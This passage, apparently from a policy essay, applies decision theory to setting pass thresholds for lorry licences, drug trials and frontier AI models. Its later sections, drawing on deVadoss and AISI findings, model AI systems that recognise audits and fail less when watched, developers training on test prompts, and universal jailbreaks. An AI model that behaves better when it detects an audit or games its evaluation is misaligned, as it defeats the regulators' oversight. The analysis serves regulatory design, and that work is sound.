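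Sherratt and O'Neill simulated learners that started with almost no information and saw 200 cases each. The best possible threshold was 0.549. Thompson sampling learned an average threshold of 0.536, and Softmax, a strategy that accepts a case more often the better it looks, learned 0.550. Individual runs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.22, or roughly 2 points on the 100-point lorry scale. In an experiment, 36 volunteers who each judged 50 grey circles earned more than they would have by guessing, but less than someone who knew the best threshold from the start.

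Suppose a new driving school opens, and the authority thinks it equally likely that 5% or 30% of its pupils with a certain score are unacceptable. The average is 17.5%, which is above the 9% limit for L = 10, so the authority should refuse these pupils if it considers only the present applicant. But suppose it licenses 20 of them, finds out how they drive, and continues only if no more than two prove unacceptable. Measured in false refusals, the trial does an average net harm of about 18, and each later pupil brings an average gain of about 0.17. The expected gain therefore outweighs the harm if at least 111 more pupils apply. With 1,000 pupils in total, the overall gain is about 145.

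Experimenting does the least harm just below the threshold. Lowering the lorry threshold from 1.05 to 0.85 licenses 47 more drivers per 1,000 applicants and adds harm equal to about 10 false refusals. Licensing 47 of the refused drivers at random would add harm equal to about 137. However, the authority can use results from borderline drivers to predict how low scorers would do only if it knows how risk changes with the score. Sherratt and O'Neill assume that the log odds change linearly with the score, which is right for two bell curves with equal noise but could be badly wrong for a real test.

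This reasoning fails when one false approval would be catastrophic. Suppose there will be N applicants of some kind, including the present one, and the authority would refuse them all without experimenting. An experimental licence with a probability p of being a false approval has an expected harm of L × p. It can avoid at most one false refusal per applicant, so it cannot be worthwhile if L × p is greater than N. For example, if 20 AI models will come up for release and the first has a 5% chance of being unacceptable, experimenting cannot be worthwhile when L is above 400. A large enough catastrophe could also leave nobody to use what was learned.

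The simulations aren't evidence against this, because they penalized a wrong acceptance only half as heavily as a missed opportunity. They also gave the learner clear feedback immediately, whereas a dangerous driver may go years without a crash. An authority that can see how refused applicants turn out has no reason to experiment. A drug regulator can partly see this when another country has approved a medicine that the regulator refused.

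### Rules that do without a base rate

When experimenting is too slow or too dangerous, the authority can choose a threshold by some other principle. The table gives the results for the lorry simulator with L = 10. The last column shows what the base rate would have to be for an authority that knew it to choose the same threshold.

| Rule | Pass threshold | Unacceptable drivers who get a licence | Acceptable drivers who do not | Base rate that would justify it |
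|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-approval rate fixed at 5% | 1.64 | 5% | 36% | 27% |
| False-approval rate fixed at 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 63% | 59% |
| Minimax loss | Refuse everyone | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimax regret | 1.75 | 4% | 40% | 31% |
| Base rate of 5% to 20%, smallest worst-case harm | 1.46 | 7% | 29% | 20% |
| Base rate of 5% to 20%, smallest worst-case regret | 1.12 | 13% | 19% | 11% |

Neyman and Pearson's approach is to fix the false-approval rate, the share of unacceptable applicants who pass. This assumes that the authority knows what rate it can tolerate, and it doesn't guarantee a limit on the share of licensees who are unacceptable. With the rate fixed at 5%, unacceptable drivers would make up under 1% of licensees at a base rate of 10%, but 41% at a base rate of 90%. The calculation doesn't include the cost ratio, so an authority that picks 5% by convention has accepted some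 combination of L and π without stating which.

A minimax rule chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Minimax loss compares each result with licensing nobody. Refusing everyone then changes nothing, whereas any rule that licenses some applicants could make things worse if all of them were unacceptable. Minimizing the worst loss therefore means refusing everyone, which amounts to assuming that the whole pool is unacceptable. Tetenov credits the economist Charles Manski with showing that this criterion would never approve an innovation. It is hard to defend as a general policy, because an authority that always refuses does not need a test.

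Minimax regret compares each decision with the best one the authority could have made if it had known the truth. Refusing a good driver now counts as a failure too. (The harm totals used for the lorry drivers already work this way, because they count every false refusal as 1.) The worst cases are a pool with only unacceptable drivers and a pool with only acceptable ones, and the rule balances them:

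$$L\times P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unacceptable})=P(\text{fail}\mid\text{acceptable})$$

With L = 10, both sides equal about 0.4 at a threshold of 1.75, so the expected harm is about 400 per 1,000 applicants whatever the base rate is. That can be much more harm than necessary. At a base rate of 1%, for example, licensing everybody without a test would do only a quarter as much.

The threshold also depends on how harm grows with an applicant's shortfall. If skill comes in degrees and every false approval is equally bad, the hardest applicants to judge are those just above and just below the required standard, because the test barely distinguishes them. Minimax regret then limits the false-approval rate to 1/(1 + L). As Tetenov notes, L = 19 gives the conventional 5% test and L = 99 gives a 1% test. But if harm is proportional to the shortfall, and shortfalls and surpluses count equally, the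 authority approves anyone whose measured skill is above the standard. To justify a 5% test on that basis, losses would have to count 102 times as much as gains. With the required skill at 50 points, noise of 10 and L = 10, the threshold is about 63 if the size of an error doesn't matter and about 58.5 if harm is proportional to it.

### A range of plausible base rates

Most authorities know something about the base rate. Suppose the lorry authority is confident that between 5% and 20% of applicants are unacceptable. If it minimises the worst expected harm within that range, it sets its threshold as if the base rate were 20%. That threshold, 1.46, is too strict if the true rate is 5%, and causes about 103 more units of harm per 1,000 applicants than necessary. If the authority instead minimises the largest avoidable harm, its threshold is 1.12, and the avoidable harm is at most about 33 units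 per 1,000 applicants anywhere in the range. This seems the better choice when the authority can defend the range, because it keeps avoidable harm fairly low whether the true rate is high or low.

An authority that is willing to assign probabilities to the possible base rates needs only their average, because the expected harm at any threshold changes linearly with the base rate. If 5% and 20% are equally likely, it can use 12.5%, which gives a threshold of 1.18. This works for a single decision, but if the authority can learn from its early licences, the spread between the two figures also matters, as it did for the new driving school.

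All these methods depend on the range reflecting what the authority actually believes about the base rate. Under the worst-case harm rule, extending the upper end to 50% just to be safe would raise the threshold from 1.46 to 1.75. Extending it further would not raise the threshold again, because at 1.75 the expected harm is the same at any base rate.

### Guard bands in measurement

Engineers who check products against a legal limit often know little about a product before they measure it. They commonly use a guard band, a margin between the limit and the pass threshold. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106, describes the method. A joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies wrote the guide, which calls the probability of a false approval the consumer's risk and the probability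 of a false refusal the producer's risk, after the people each error usually harms.

Without a guard band, a product that measures exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of breaking it. A common choice is a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. If the errors follow a bell curve, an accepted product then has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit, and the chance is that high only if the product measures exactly at the pass threshold.

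When a wrongful penalty is the worse mistake, the margin can also favour the person being tested. In one of the guide's examples, police use a radar with an uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h. They should issue a ticket only if the radar reads 107 km/h or more.

The guide distinguishes the risk averaged over all items from the risk for the item in hand, and its example of a resistor factory shows how far apart they can be. The resistors must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500. The factory's output has a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10% of resistors are outside the limits. An ohmmeter with an uncertainty of 0.04 ohms checks each one, and the factory accepts those that measure within 0.18 ohms of the target. For an average batch of 100, OIML gives these results:

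| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the limits | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Within the limits | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Inspection reduces the share of faulty resistors from 10% to about 1% among those accepted. But a resistor that measures 1,500.18 ohms, and so only just passes, has a 16% chance of being faulty, given that measurement and what the factory knows about its output. Somebody who needs one resistor for a critical machine should care about the 16%, though a customer who buys thousands may care only about the 1%.

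The factory could protect that buyer with a full guard band of 0.08 ohms, but it would then wrongly reject about a quarter of its output instead of 7%. An AI regulator is more like the buyer of one resistor than the buyer of thousands, because it decides on a few models and each decision may matter greatly.

A standard guard band replaces the base rate with an assumption that every true value is equally plausible before the measurement. This can fail badly when applicants are weak on average. Suppose lorry drivers need a skill of 50, the simulator's noise is 10 points, and the authority adds a guard band of 20, making the threshold 70. If applicants average 60 with a spread of 10, a driver who scores exactly 70 has a 1.7% chance of being below the required skill. If they average 40 with the same spread, the chance is 24%, about ten times the 2.3% implied by the guard band.

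The guide also assumes that testers have corrected all significant systematic errors they know of. This matters for AI because rules such as the EU's code of practice refer to safety margins, and a margin based only on random error would not cover weak elicitation.

### How far does the FDA let prior information in?

Drug regulators have more past data than most authorities, but they have traditionally kept it out of the formal pass threshold. The FDA's non-binding draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) would allow more of that data into the threshold, and it describes three ways of deciding what counts as a successful trial.

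A company can calibrate its Bayesian analysis so that a useless drug has no more than the usual 2.5% chance of success. In a simple trial with a fixed prior, this leaves the threshold for the trial result unchanged. A more optimistic prior raises the final probability that the drug works, but the company must then require a higher probability to keep the error rate at 2.5%, and the two changes cancel out. The draft recommends calibration mainly for complicated trials whose design changes during the trial, or for trials with no useful prior information.

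Under the second method, a trial succeeds if the final probability that the drug's benefit exceeds some minimum is above a chosen level. In the draft's example, a drug has a 98% probability of working, and the authority must decide whether the remaining 2% chance that it does not work is low enough in the circumstances. An authority that required exactly 98% would be treating a false approval as 49 times as bad as a false refusal. Here prior information does change the threshold for new evidence, because a drug with a better starting probability needs less of it.

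The third method comes closest to the rule based on L and π. It sets the threshold to minimise expected loss, including the harm of approving an ineffective drug and the harm of refusing an effective one. The draft mentions this method as a possibility but proposes no values for the harms.

The draft also describes sceptical priors, which assume at the outset that a drug is unlikely to have a large effect. If several closely related drugs have failed, for instance, a company could build that record into the analysis. This is much like using a higher base rate for a poor pool. The draft acknowledges that it has "not been standard practice" in drug development.

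Companies that want to use prior information favouring a drug should specify it before the trial, show that it is relevant and give strong reasons for using it. They have proposed this most often for children's medicines and rare diseases, where large trials are difficult, and the FDA would consider other uses case by case. In 2022, the agency approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections, after a phase 3 analysis that formally included results from an earlier trial of the same product.

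Skipping calibration also requires the FDA's agreement, as *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) emphasises. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, called it discouraging that the guidance lists calibration first, and described a case where mixing Bayesian and frequentist reasoning causes problems. The criticism has some force for trials with good prior data, but a company chooses which prior to propose and profits from an optimistic one. The FDA therefore has reason to insist on a fixed error rate when it cannot check the prior independently.

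For trials without calibration, the draft suggests simulating many trials and calculating how often the drug is effective in the successful ones. A patient would want to know this figure. It depends on the assumed prior, so the draft advises companies to repeat the simulations with pessimistic assumptions, in effect using a range of base rates.

### How many frontier AI models are unacceptable?

Nobody has a well-supported base rate for frontier AI models, and the available evidence supports very different rates depending on what "unacceptable" means. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025. The Institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards it tested. If a model is unacceptable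 whenever experts can find a universal jailbreak, the base rate was close to 100%.

A less strict definition would consider how much work a jailbreak takes. For certain types of malicious request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. If the standard were set between those two levels, one model would pass and the other would fail. The base rate would then depend on how many hours of skilled work the authority expects an attacker to put in.

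Developers have judged few models to be past the highest capability thresholds in their own rules. In one negative finding, METR assessed that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. If only models past such a threshold are unacceptable, the base rate so far has been low. That estimate relies on evaluations with the errors described earlier, and weak elicitation would make it too low.

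The two extremes lead to very different policies. With the lorry simulator's separation and L = 10, a base rate of 2% gives a threshold of 0.21, at which the authority refuses about 4% of acceptable applicants. A base rate of 98% gives a threshold of 4.10, at which it refuses about 98% of them. There is little point in arguing over a test's exact false-approval rate until the authority has decided what it is testing for.

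The base rate that matters for licensing depends on models' capabilities and safeguards together, so neither count measures it. If practically all safeguards can be broken with resources that attackers would be willing to spend, the base rate is roughly the share of models with dangerous capabilities. If the most capable models also have much stronger safeguards, the base rate could be considerably lower. To estimate it, an authority would need capability and safeguard results for the same models, and some evidence of what attackers do.

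Even perfect records would leave the base rate very uncertain, because there are so few models. If an authority had reviewed 20 independent releases and found none unacceptable, the 95% upper confidence limit on the base rate would still be 14%. Models from the same developer share data and methods, so 20 actual releases provide less information than 20 independent ones. For now, a stated range for the base rate is more defensible than a single figure.

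### Should each developer have its own base rate?

An authority could use a developer's own record instead of an industry average. Developers seem to differ, since the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that protection still varies across companies. If one developer's models are unacceptable more often than others', a single base rate makes the threshold too lenient for that developer and too strict for the rest. The objection to penalising a Southern driving pupil for other people's driving is also weaker here, because a developer is largely responsible for its own record.

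The difficulty is that the records are short. A developer with five releases and no unacceptable ones would have a base rate of zero, and the formula would then approve its next model whatever the tests showed. A common remedy is to blend the record with the industry average. Suppose the average is 10%, and the authority gives it the same weight as ten earlier models, one of them unacceptable. With L = 10 and a separation of 2, the results are:

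| Developer's record | Base rate from the record alone | Threshold | Blended base rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No releases | Unknown | None | 10% | 1.05 |
| 0 unacceptable out of 5 | 0% | Approve everything | 6.7% | 0.83 |
| 2 unacceptable out of 5 | 40% | 1.95 | 20% | 1.46 |

The blended figures move the threshold by a sensible amount, but the weight of ten models is a judgement, and a developer with a clean record will argue for a smaller weight. Five clean releases are weak evidence, because a developer whose models are unacceptable 20% of the time would still have a 33% chance of producing five acceptable ones in a row.

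A developer's past models may also be very different from the one it now wants licensed. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, success rates on tasks related to self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A developer that released harmless models in 2023 had not yet had to release a dangerous one safely. If the authority lowered its threshold because of that record, it would be most lenient just when the developer's models were becoming more dangerous.

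Rewarding clean records could also discourage honesty. A developer that looks hard for faults in its released models and publishes what it finds will have a worse record than one that doesn't look. The record also leaves out models that the authority refused or the developer withheld, so it has the same gap as the lorry authority's data on licensed drivers.

Given these problems, the case for letting a bad record raise the threshold is stronger than the case for letting a good one lower it, at least when L is large. The authority could learn more from a developer's record by checking the developer's forecasts. Each release provides only one data point on whether a model was acceptable, but OpenAI's deployment simulation predicted the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour per release, and the developer could compare each prediction with the actual rate. If a developer's forecasts had repeatedly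 been too optimistic, the authority would have a specific reason to discount the next set and a rough idea of how much to discount it.

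## How do applicants respond to the threshold?

The pass threshold partly determines the base rate, because people are more likely to apply if they expect to pass. A lenient test attracts unacceptable applicants who would not have taken a strict one. An authority that lowers its threshold because it sees few unacceptable applicants may therefore start to see many more.

Suppose that 900 acceptable and 900 unacceptable drivers want a lorry licence, and that each driver knows which kind they are. The licence is worth $10,000 to each driver, and the test costs $500. On a scale where acceptable drivers average 2 and unacceptable drivers average 0, a threshold of 1.64 gives an unacceptable driver a 5% chance of passing. That chance is worth $500, so the driver only breaks even on average. An acceptable driver has a 64% chance, worth about $6,400. If the threshold is slightly higher, only acceptable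 drivers apply, and the authority finds nothing wrong with any of its licensees. If it concluded that the base rate of unacceptable applicants was zero, it would license everybody under the formula for a known base rate. The 900 unacceptable drivers would then apply too, and half of all licensees would be unacceptable.

### Making the test a losing bet

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, turned this idea into a general rule. An applicant pays c for the test, whatever the result, and gains b if the authority approves. If α is the false-approval rate, applying is a losing bet for an unacceptable applicant when

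$$\alpha\,b<c,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \alpha<\frac{c}{b}.$$

If applicants know their own quality and care only about their average profit, a test that meets this condition deters every unacceptable applicant. The authority doesn't need to know the base rate or the cost ratio L to set such a test. It should not make the test much stricter than c/b requires, because a stricter test refuses more acceptable applicants without deterring any more unacceptable ones.

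Deterrence also makes the minimax-loss rule usable. An authority following that rule would otherwise refuse everyone, but if unacceptable applicants stay away, it can license some acceptable applicants without risking harm from false approvals.

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts the deterrent level at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large final trial before a company seeks approval for a drug. In later lecture slides, Tetenov divides an average trial cost of $119.2 million by an average profit of $802 million per approved drug to get 14.9%. The profit figure is actually the average research spending per approved drug, which other economists had found to be about equal to average profit. Drugs in the top tenth have 5.5 times the average sales, so their deterrent level is 2.7%.

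The FDA has proposed accepting one trial instead of two. By these figures, a useless drug's 2.5% chance of passing one trial is worth about $20 million for an average drug and $110 million for a top seller. Both amounts are less than the trial would cost, so requiring one trial would be enough to stop companies from testing drugs they know are useless, but not from testing useless drugs they believe work.

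The costs of earlier stages can add to the deterrent. A calculation in The Cancer Letter starts with 400 ineffective drugs, of which 360 fail in Phase II at $5 million each. The other 40 go through Phase III for a total of $880 million, and one of them passes by luck. That false approval costs the company about $2.7 billion, three times the cost of the Phase III trials alone. But the Phase II spending deters only a company that knows from the start that its drugs don't work. A company that finds out after Phase II has already spent that money, so only the cost of Phase III can deter it.

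### Fees and penalties

Suppose that an evaluation costs an AI developer $10 million and that approval is worth $10 billion. The deterrent level is then 0.1%. If the test has a separation of 2, only 14% of acceptable models would pass. The authority could use a more lenient test if it charged a fee or punished developers whose licensed models turned out to be unacceptable:

| Arrangement | Deterrent false-approval rate | Acceptable models that pass | Average profit from submitting an acceptable model |
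|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million evaluation | 0.1% | 14% | $1.4 billion |
| With a $90 million fee | 1% | 37% | $3.6 billion |
| With a $490 million fee | 5% | 64% | $5.9 billion |
| With a 50% chance of a $15 billion penalty after a false approval | 0.4% | 26% | $2.6 billion |

Developers with acceptable models benefit from a high fee because it lets the authority use a test that they are much more likely to pass. The penalty reduces the gain from a false approval, here from $10 billion to an average of $2.5 billion. If the expected penalty were more than $10 billion, it would deter applicants with unacceptable models without any test. But a developer cannot pay more than it owns, and a court may be unable to establish that its model caused the harm.

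Tetenov considers an extreme case in which the authority makes applicants spend as much as a borderline innovation would earn, then approves everyone who pays. This works only if good innovations earn more than bad ones. It could fail badly for AI if the most dangerous models were also the most profitable.

### Deterring applicants or screening them

The base-rate rule treats the applicants as fixed, so it can give the wrong threshold when applicants respond to the threshold. The next table uses the lorry driver example again, with L = 10 and a deterrent threshold of 1.64, and shows the total harm per 1,000 people who want a licence, measured in false refusals.

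| Share of would-be applicants who are unacceptable | Threshold from the base-rate rule | Harm at that threshold | Harm at the deterrent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 301 | 325 |
| 20% | 1.46 | 380 | 289 |
| 50% | 2.15 | 280 | 181 |

When only 10% of drivers are unacceptable, the authority does slightly better with the lower threshold. Unacceptable drivers apply and the authority licenses some of them, but it also refuses fewer acceptable ones. When more than about 12% are unacceptable, the authority does better with a threshold high enough to deter them from applying. At 50%, the base-rate rule is stricter than necessary, because a threshold of 1.64 is enough to deter them.

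Tetenov proves a similar result for quality that varies by degrees. If some potential applicants are good, the best threshold for an authority that knows how quality is distributed among them is always below the deterrent one. Lowering the threshold slightly from the deterrent level attracts only applicants who are barely below the standard and do little harm, while it improves every good applicant's chances. As bad applicants become more common, the best threshold rises towards the deterrent one, whereas the threshold under the base-rate rule rises without limit.

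Deterrence therefore makes the most sense when there could be a huge number of bad applications. Tetenov gives the example of education reforms, since anybody could propose thousands of useless ones if a lucky result were enough to get one adopted.

### When applicants choose the size of the test

Tetenov's basic rule takes the cost of the test as given, but a drug company can decide how many patients to enrol. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, by Hossain and colleagues, presents a model in which applicants choose the size of their trial and each extra patient costs money. A company with an ineffective product that still applies will run the smallest trial allowed, since more data would only make the product's weakness clearer. A company with an effective product may pay for a larger trial, or may not apply at all if it expects too little revenue.

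The model has a critical significance level at which a product exactly as good as existing ones would just break even by applying. At stricter levels, no ineffective product applies, so tightening the test further can only keep out effective ones. The authority should therefore never set the level below the critical one, whatever the mix of products and however much worse it considers a false approval than missing an effective product. It may want to set a higher level if approving more effective products is worth some false approvals.

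Hossain and colleagues used rough public data on costs and revenues to estimate the critical level. It was close to 5% for drugs with about the median revenue in each category they studied, and between 10% and 20% for a cancer drug expected to earn about $5 billion. A fixed 5% standard could therefore discourage companies from developing effective drugs for small markets. The calculation assumes a single test and depends on uncertain estimates of lifetime revenue, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular threshold.

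An authority that looks only at applicants could easily misread the effect of changing its threshold. If it lowers the threshold, companies with barely effective products start to apply, and many of those products fail the evaluation. The refusal rate among effective products that apply can then rise, so the change might seem to have made things worse even though the authority approves more effective products in total.

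### Testing several products at once

A company can also improve its odds by testing several products or groups of patients in one trial. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, extend Tetenov's rule to this case. If a trial costs C, tests J equally valuable claims and earns the company b for each one approved, the deterrent level for each claim is

$$\alpha=\frac{C}{b\,J}.$$

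If a trial costs the same however many claims it tests, the significance level for each claim should be divided by the number of claims, which is called a Bonferroni correction. But if testing ten claims costs ten times as much as testing one, no correction is necessary, because the company pays the full price for each chance of a lucky result.

Clinical trials fall between these cases. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Viviano and colleagues use an estimate that 46% of the cost of an average Phase III trial is fixed. If a 5% significance level is right for one claim, their formula gives 3.2% for each of two claims and 2.6% for each of three, and the level never falls below 1.4%. A standard correction would give 2.5% and 1.7%, and the level would keep falling towards zero as claims are added. Larger trials also justify a looser level because they cost more. If 2.5% is right for a trial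 of ordinary size, 3.2% is right for one twice as large.

The authority doesn't need to know the exact cost, since it can use a cautious lower estimate and still deter bad applicants. But if it bases the level on the number of claims in a trial, a company could present one trial as several to qualify for a looser standard.

A similar problem could arise if a developer submitted ten versions of an AI model and needed only one licence. Suppose testing the first version costs $10 million and each of the other nine costs $1 million, for a total of $19 million. If one approval is worth $10 billion, the chance that any of the ten wrongly passes must be below 0.19% to deter the developer. If the results are independent, each version's chance of wrongly passing must be below about 0.019%, about a fifth of the rate that would deter a single submission.

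### Trying again after a failure

An unacceptable applicant with a 5% chance of passing has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts, and a 40% chance in ten. For the lorry simulator with a threshold of 1.64, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Unacceptable drivers who eventually pass | Acceptable drivers who eventually pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
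| 1 | 5% | 64% | 12.8 |
| 3 | 14% | 95% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 23% | 99% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | over 99.9% | 2.5 |

Retakes do no harm if every attempt costs the full price and drivers know their own quality. Tetenov points out that an applicant who would lose money on average from one attempt would also lose money on average from many. Acceptable drivers who fail through bad luck will try again, and nearly all will eventually pass. But cheap retakes no longer deter unacceptable drivers. If the first attempt cost $500 and later ones cost $50, an unacceptable driver would spend about $1,450 on average to get a licence worth $10,000.

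Retakes are also more dangerous when unacceptable applicants believe they are acceptable, because the cost will not deter them. The authority should then look at how many attempts an applicant needed. On the simulator, an acceptable driver is 12.8 times as likely as an unacceptable one to pass at the first attempt, but an unacceptable driver is nearly four times as likely to pass for the first time at the fifth, because few acceptable drivers fail four times in a row. The authority can avoid this problem by averaging an applicant's scores instead of counting only the best. With five sittings and a false-approval rate of 5%, averaging would pass 99.8% of acceptable drivers.

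Researchers who analyse data in several ways until they get a significant result, a practice called p-hacking, create the same problem. McCloskey and Michaillat (2024), in *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, calculate how strict a test must be to keep false positives at the intended rate after researchers have adapted to the stricter standard. When they fitted their model to medical science, they got one fifth of the usual significance level. A two-sided test at 5% would move to 1%, so a result would have to lie at least 2.58 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This correction is about the same as allowing for five independent attempts, which at 1% each give a 4.9% chance of at least one false positive. An authority that licenses AI models could use the same method, but it would have to estimate how often developers retry.

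A California law quoted in the California Acupuncture Board's *Other Boards’ Policy Regarding Exam Retakes* (2014) required doctors to pass the last step of the national licensing exam within four attempts. Health Education England's *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re sits, timing and frequency* recommends the same limit, followed by more training, and warns that later passes without retraining are likely to be false positives. The simulator happens to produce a similar result, since the fourth attempt is the first at which a pass counts slightly against the driver.

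Other boards make retakes harder to get or harder to pass. The American Board of Orthodontics' *Scenario-based Clinical Exam Retake Policy* requires candidates who fail three times to wait two years and explain in a petition how their preparation will change. The Maine Board of Licensure in Medicine's *Jurisprudence Exam* (2017) sets the pass mark for its test of medical law at 75 on the first attempt and 90 on the second, and requires applicants who fail again to appear before a committee. An AI authority could similarly ask a developer what it has changed since its last failure, and require stronger evidence if it has changed very little.

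### Training for the test

A developer that changes its model after a failure may make it safer or only better at the test. Health Education England's report found that exam candidates improved after further study, but that seeing the same questions again gave no advantage on longer tests. The second finding is less likely to hold for AI models, because developers can train a model directly on the kind of prompt it failed.

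Suppose such training raises the average score of unacceptable models from 0 to 1 without making them any safer, while acceptable models still average 2. At a threshold of 1.05, the false-approval rate rises from 15% to 48%. The authority could bring it back to 15% by raising the threshold to 2.05, but it would then refuse 52% of acceptable models instead of 17%. It would do better to use new test tasks that the developer has not seen.

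deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, studies several ways to exploit an audit. The paper is a single-author preprint, and all of its numbers come from calculations and simulations, not from tests of real AI systems. In its main example, an auditor checks 400 tasks and certifies a system if it fails no more than 11 of them. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time, the legal limit, should then have at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

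A developer may be able to choose what the audit covers. In one set of simulations, developers declared how often their systems would meet each of eight kinds of task, and the auditor sampled tasks accordingly. The system's true failure rate was above the limit in 421 of 500 cases. The average chance of wrongly certifying one of these 421 systems was 0.2% when developers reported truthfully and 45.7% when they could exaggerate the share of easy tasks without penalty.

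deVadoss proposes to compare each declaration with the system's real tasks and charge a penalty that grows with the square of the difference. With a penalty weight of 10, where certification is worth 1, wrongful certification fell back to 0.2%. No finite penalty of this kind can guarantee complete honesty. Halving a small exaggeration cuts the penalty by three quarters but the benefit by only about half, so a small enough exaggeration will usually pay. The method also requires someone to observe how customers use the system.

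### An audit that the system cannot recognise

Earlier results suggest that AI models can often recognise a test. deVadoss calculates what happens if a system fails 60% less often on tasks that it recognises as part of an audit:

| True failure rate | Wrongly certified if it recognises half of the audit tasks | Wrongly certified if it recognises all of them | Wrongly certified under a sealed audit |
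|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8.7% | 74.3% | 0.2% |
| 8% | 0.5% | 37.1% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | under 0.01% |

A system that fails 6% of the time would normally fail about 24 of the 400 tasks. If it recognises them all as audit tasks, and we assume this cuts its failures by 60%, it will fail fewer than 10 on average and usually pass. A system that behaved perfectly whenever it recognised an audit would always pass.

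A sealed audit checks a random sample of the system's real tasks. The auditor picks the sample before the system starts work and publishes a coded record of it, which hides the selection but prevents anyone from changing it later. Once the system has done the tasks, the auditor checks the selected ones and reveals the selection. The system cannot tell which tasks will be audited, so it cannot behave better on them. The results can also show whether the evaluator who certified the system accurately predicted its failure rate.

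This solves the recognition problem only for systems already in use, so an authority would first need to allow at least a limited release. Real users would also suffer the failures that the audit counts. That may be tolerable for a system that sometimes gives bad tax advice, but not for one that might help somebody make a biological weapon. The method also needs an independent judge who can recognise each failure afterwards without revealing to the system which tasks are under review.

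### How many mistakes should an authority allow itself?

A system may need certification many times, for instance after each update. deVadoss compares three ways for an authority to limit false approvals over 24 certifications. Under halving, the authority allows a 2.5% chance of a false approval at the first test, 1.25% at the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. With a fixed reset, it allows 5% at every test. With α-investing, it starts with an error budget, uses some of it on each test and adds to it whenever it certifies a system.

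In the harder of two simulated scenarios, 70% of the versions were acceptable and failed 2% of the time, while the rest failed exactly 5% of the time and should not have passed:

| Method | Chance of at least one false approval in 24 tests | False approvals relative to all approvals | Acceptable versions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Fixed reset | 23.1% | 1.6% | 94% |
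| α-investing | 33.8% | 2.7% | 92% |

Halving protects best against false approvals, but after the fifteenth test hardly any acceptable version passes. deVadoss favours α-investing over the fixed reset because it has a proven limit on false approvals relative to all approvals. In this simulation, though, the fixed reset did better than α-investing on all three measures. The limit would matter more if most versions were unacceptable, because a fixed reset allows the share of false approvals to grow. When the unacceptable versions failed 8% of the time, all three methods almost never certified one, so the choice of method mainly affected how many acceptable versions passed.

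A developer could evade any of these budgets by presenting one system as several, each with a new budget. deVadoss suggests giving each company a single budget to divide among its systems. This works only if the authority knows who owns each system.

A good average can also hide a high failure rate for a small group of users. Suppose a system fails 15% of the time for 1% of its users and 2% of the time for everybody else. A 400-task audit would certify it 85% of the time. To be reasonably sure of certifying a system that did work well for this group, an auditor would need about 312 tasks from the group, or 31,200 in all if it sampled users at random.

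Rules that count only a system's failures can also distort decisions after certification. In another simulation, a system's failure rate rose from 2% to 20%, and a monitor responded by handing the system's work to people. Failures fell from about 220 to 41. But if each task done by a person cost a fifth as much as a failure, the total cost rose slightly. A developer judged only on failures would still make the switch. To discourage this, an authority would have to count the cost of the replacement as well.

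### Do AI developers know what they are submitting?

Tetenov's basic rule assumes that applicants know whether they are acceptable, but AI developers often do not. OpenAI's forecasts of its own models' behaviour were sometimes far off, and a developer could easily believe that a dangerous model is safe. At the deterrent level, an applicant that knows it is unacceptable just breaks even by applying, so one with even a small chance of being acceptable expects to gain.

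Suppose a developer is 80% sure that its model is acceptable, the evaluation costs $10 million, and the false-approval rate is 0.1%. Applying is worth about $1.1 billion on average, so the developer will certainly apply. If 1,000 such models came up for release, the authority would license about 110 acceptable ones and, on average, 0.2 unacceptable ones. With L = 1,000, those false approvals would do as much harm as 200 false refusals, while licensing the acceptable models would avoid only about 110. Refusing every model would therefore be better than using the test at this threshold. The authority would have to return to the base-rate rule, which gives a threshold of 3.76 instead of 3.09.

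Tetenov shows that the deterrent test can still work for uncertain applicants, but only if approval does not become ever more profitable as quality rises and the test responds to quality in a suitable way. In his main example, the average score falls in proportion to the harm from approval, but an AI model whose release would be a thousand times worse than another's might not score much lower. Viviano and colleagues find a similar result for several claims at once, and note that the test may not deter a company that thinks its product is probably good but possibly harmful.

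Large potential profits can also attract applicants who expect their product to be unacceptable. In another of Tetenov's examples, a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its product is harmful and would earn nothing, and a 10% chance that it is good and would earn 10. The trial costs 0.5, and a good product passes 84% of the time. The expected income is 0.84, which is more than the trial costs, so the company applies, even though approving products like this one does more harm than good on average. An AI developer that expects one successful model to dominate the market could reason the same way.

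The rule also assumes that applicants don't know whether they will pass when they pay for the test. A developer that can run much the same test privately may already know the result. If a dangerous model passes the private test because the testers are poor at elicitation, it will probably pass the official test too. Its chance of a false approval is then close to 100%, even if the average for unacceptable models is 0.1%. No realistic fee would deter a developer that knew this.

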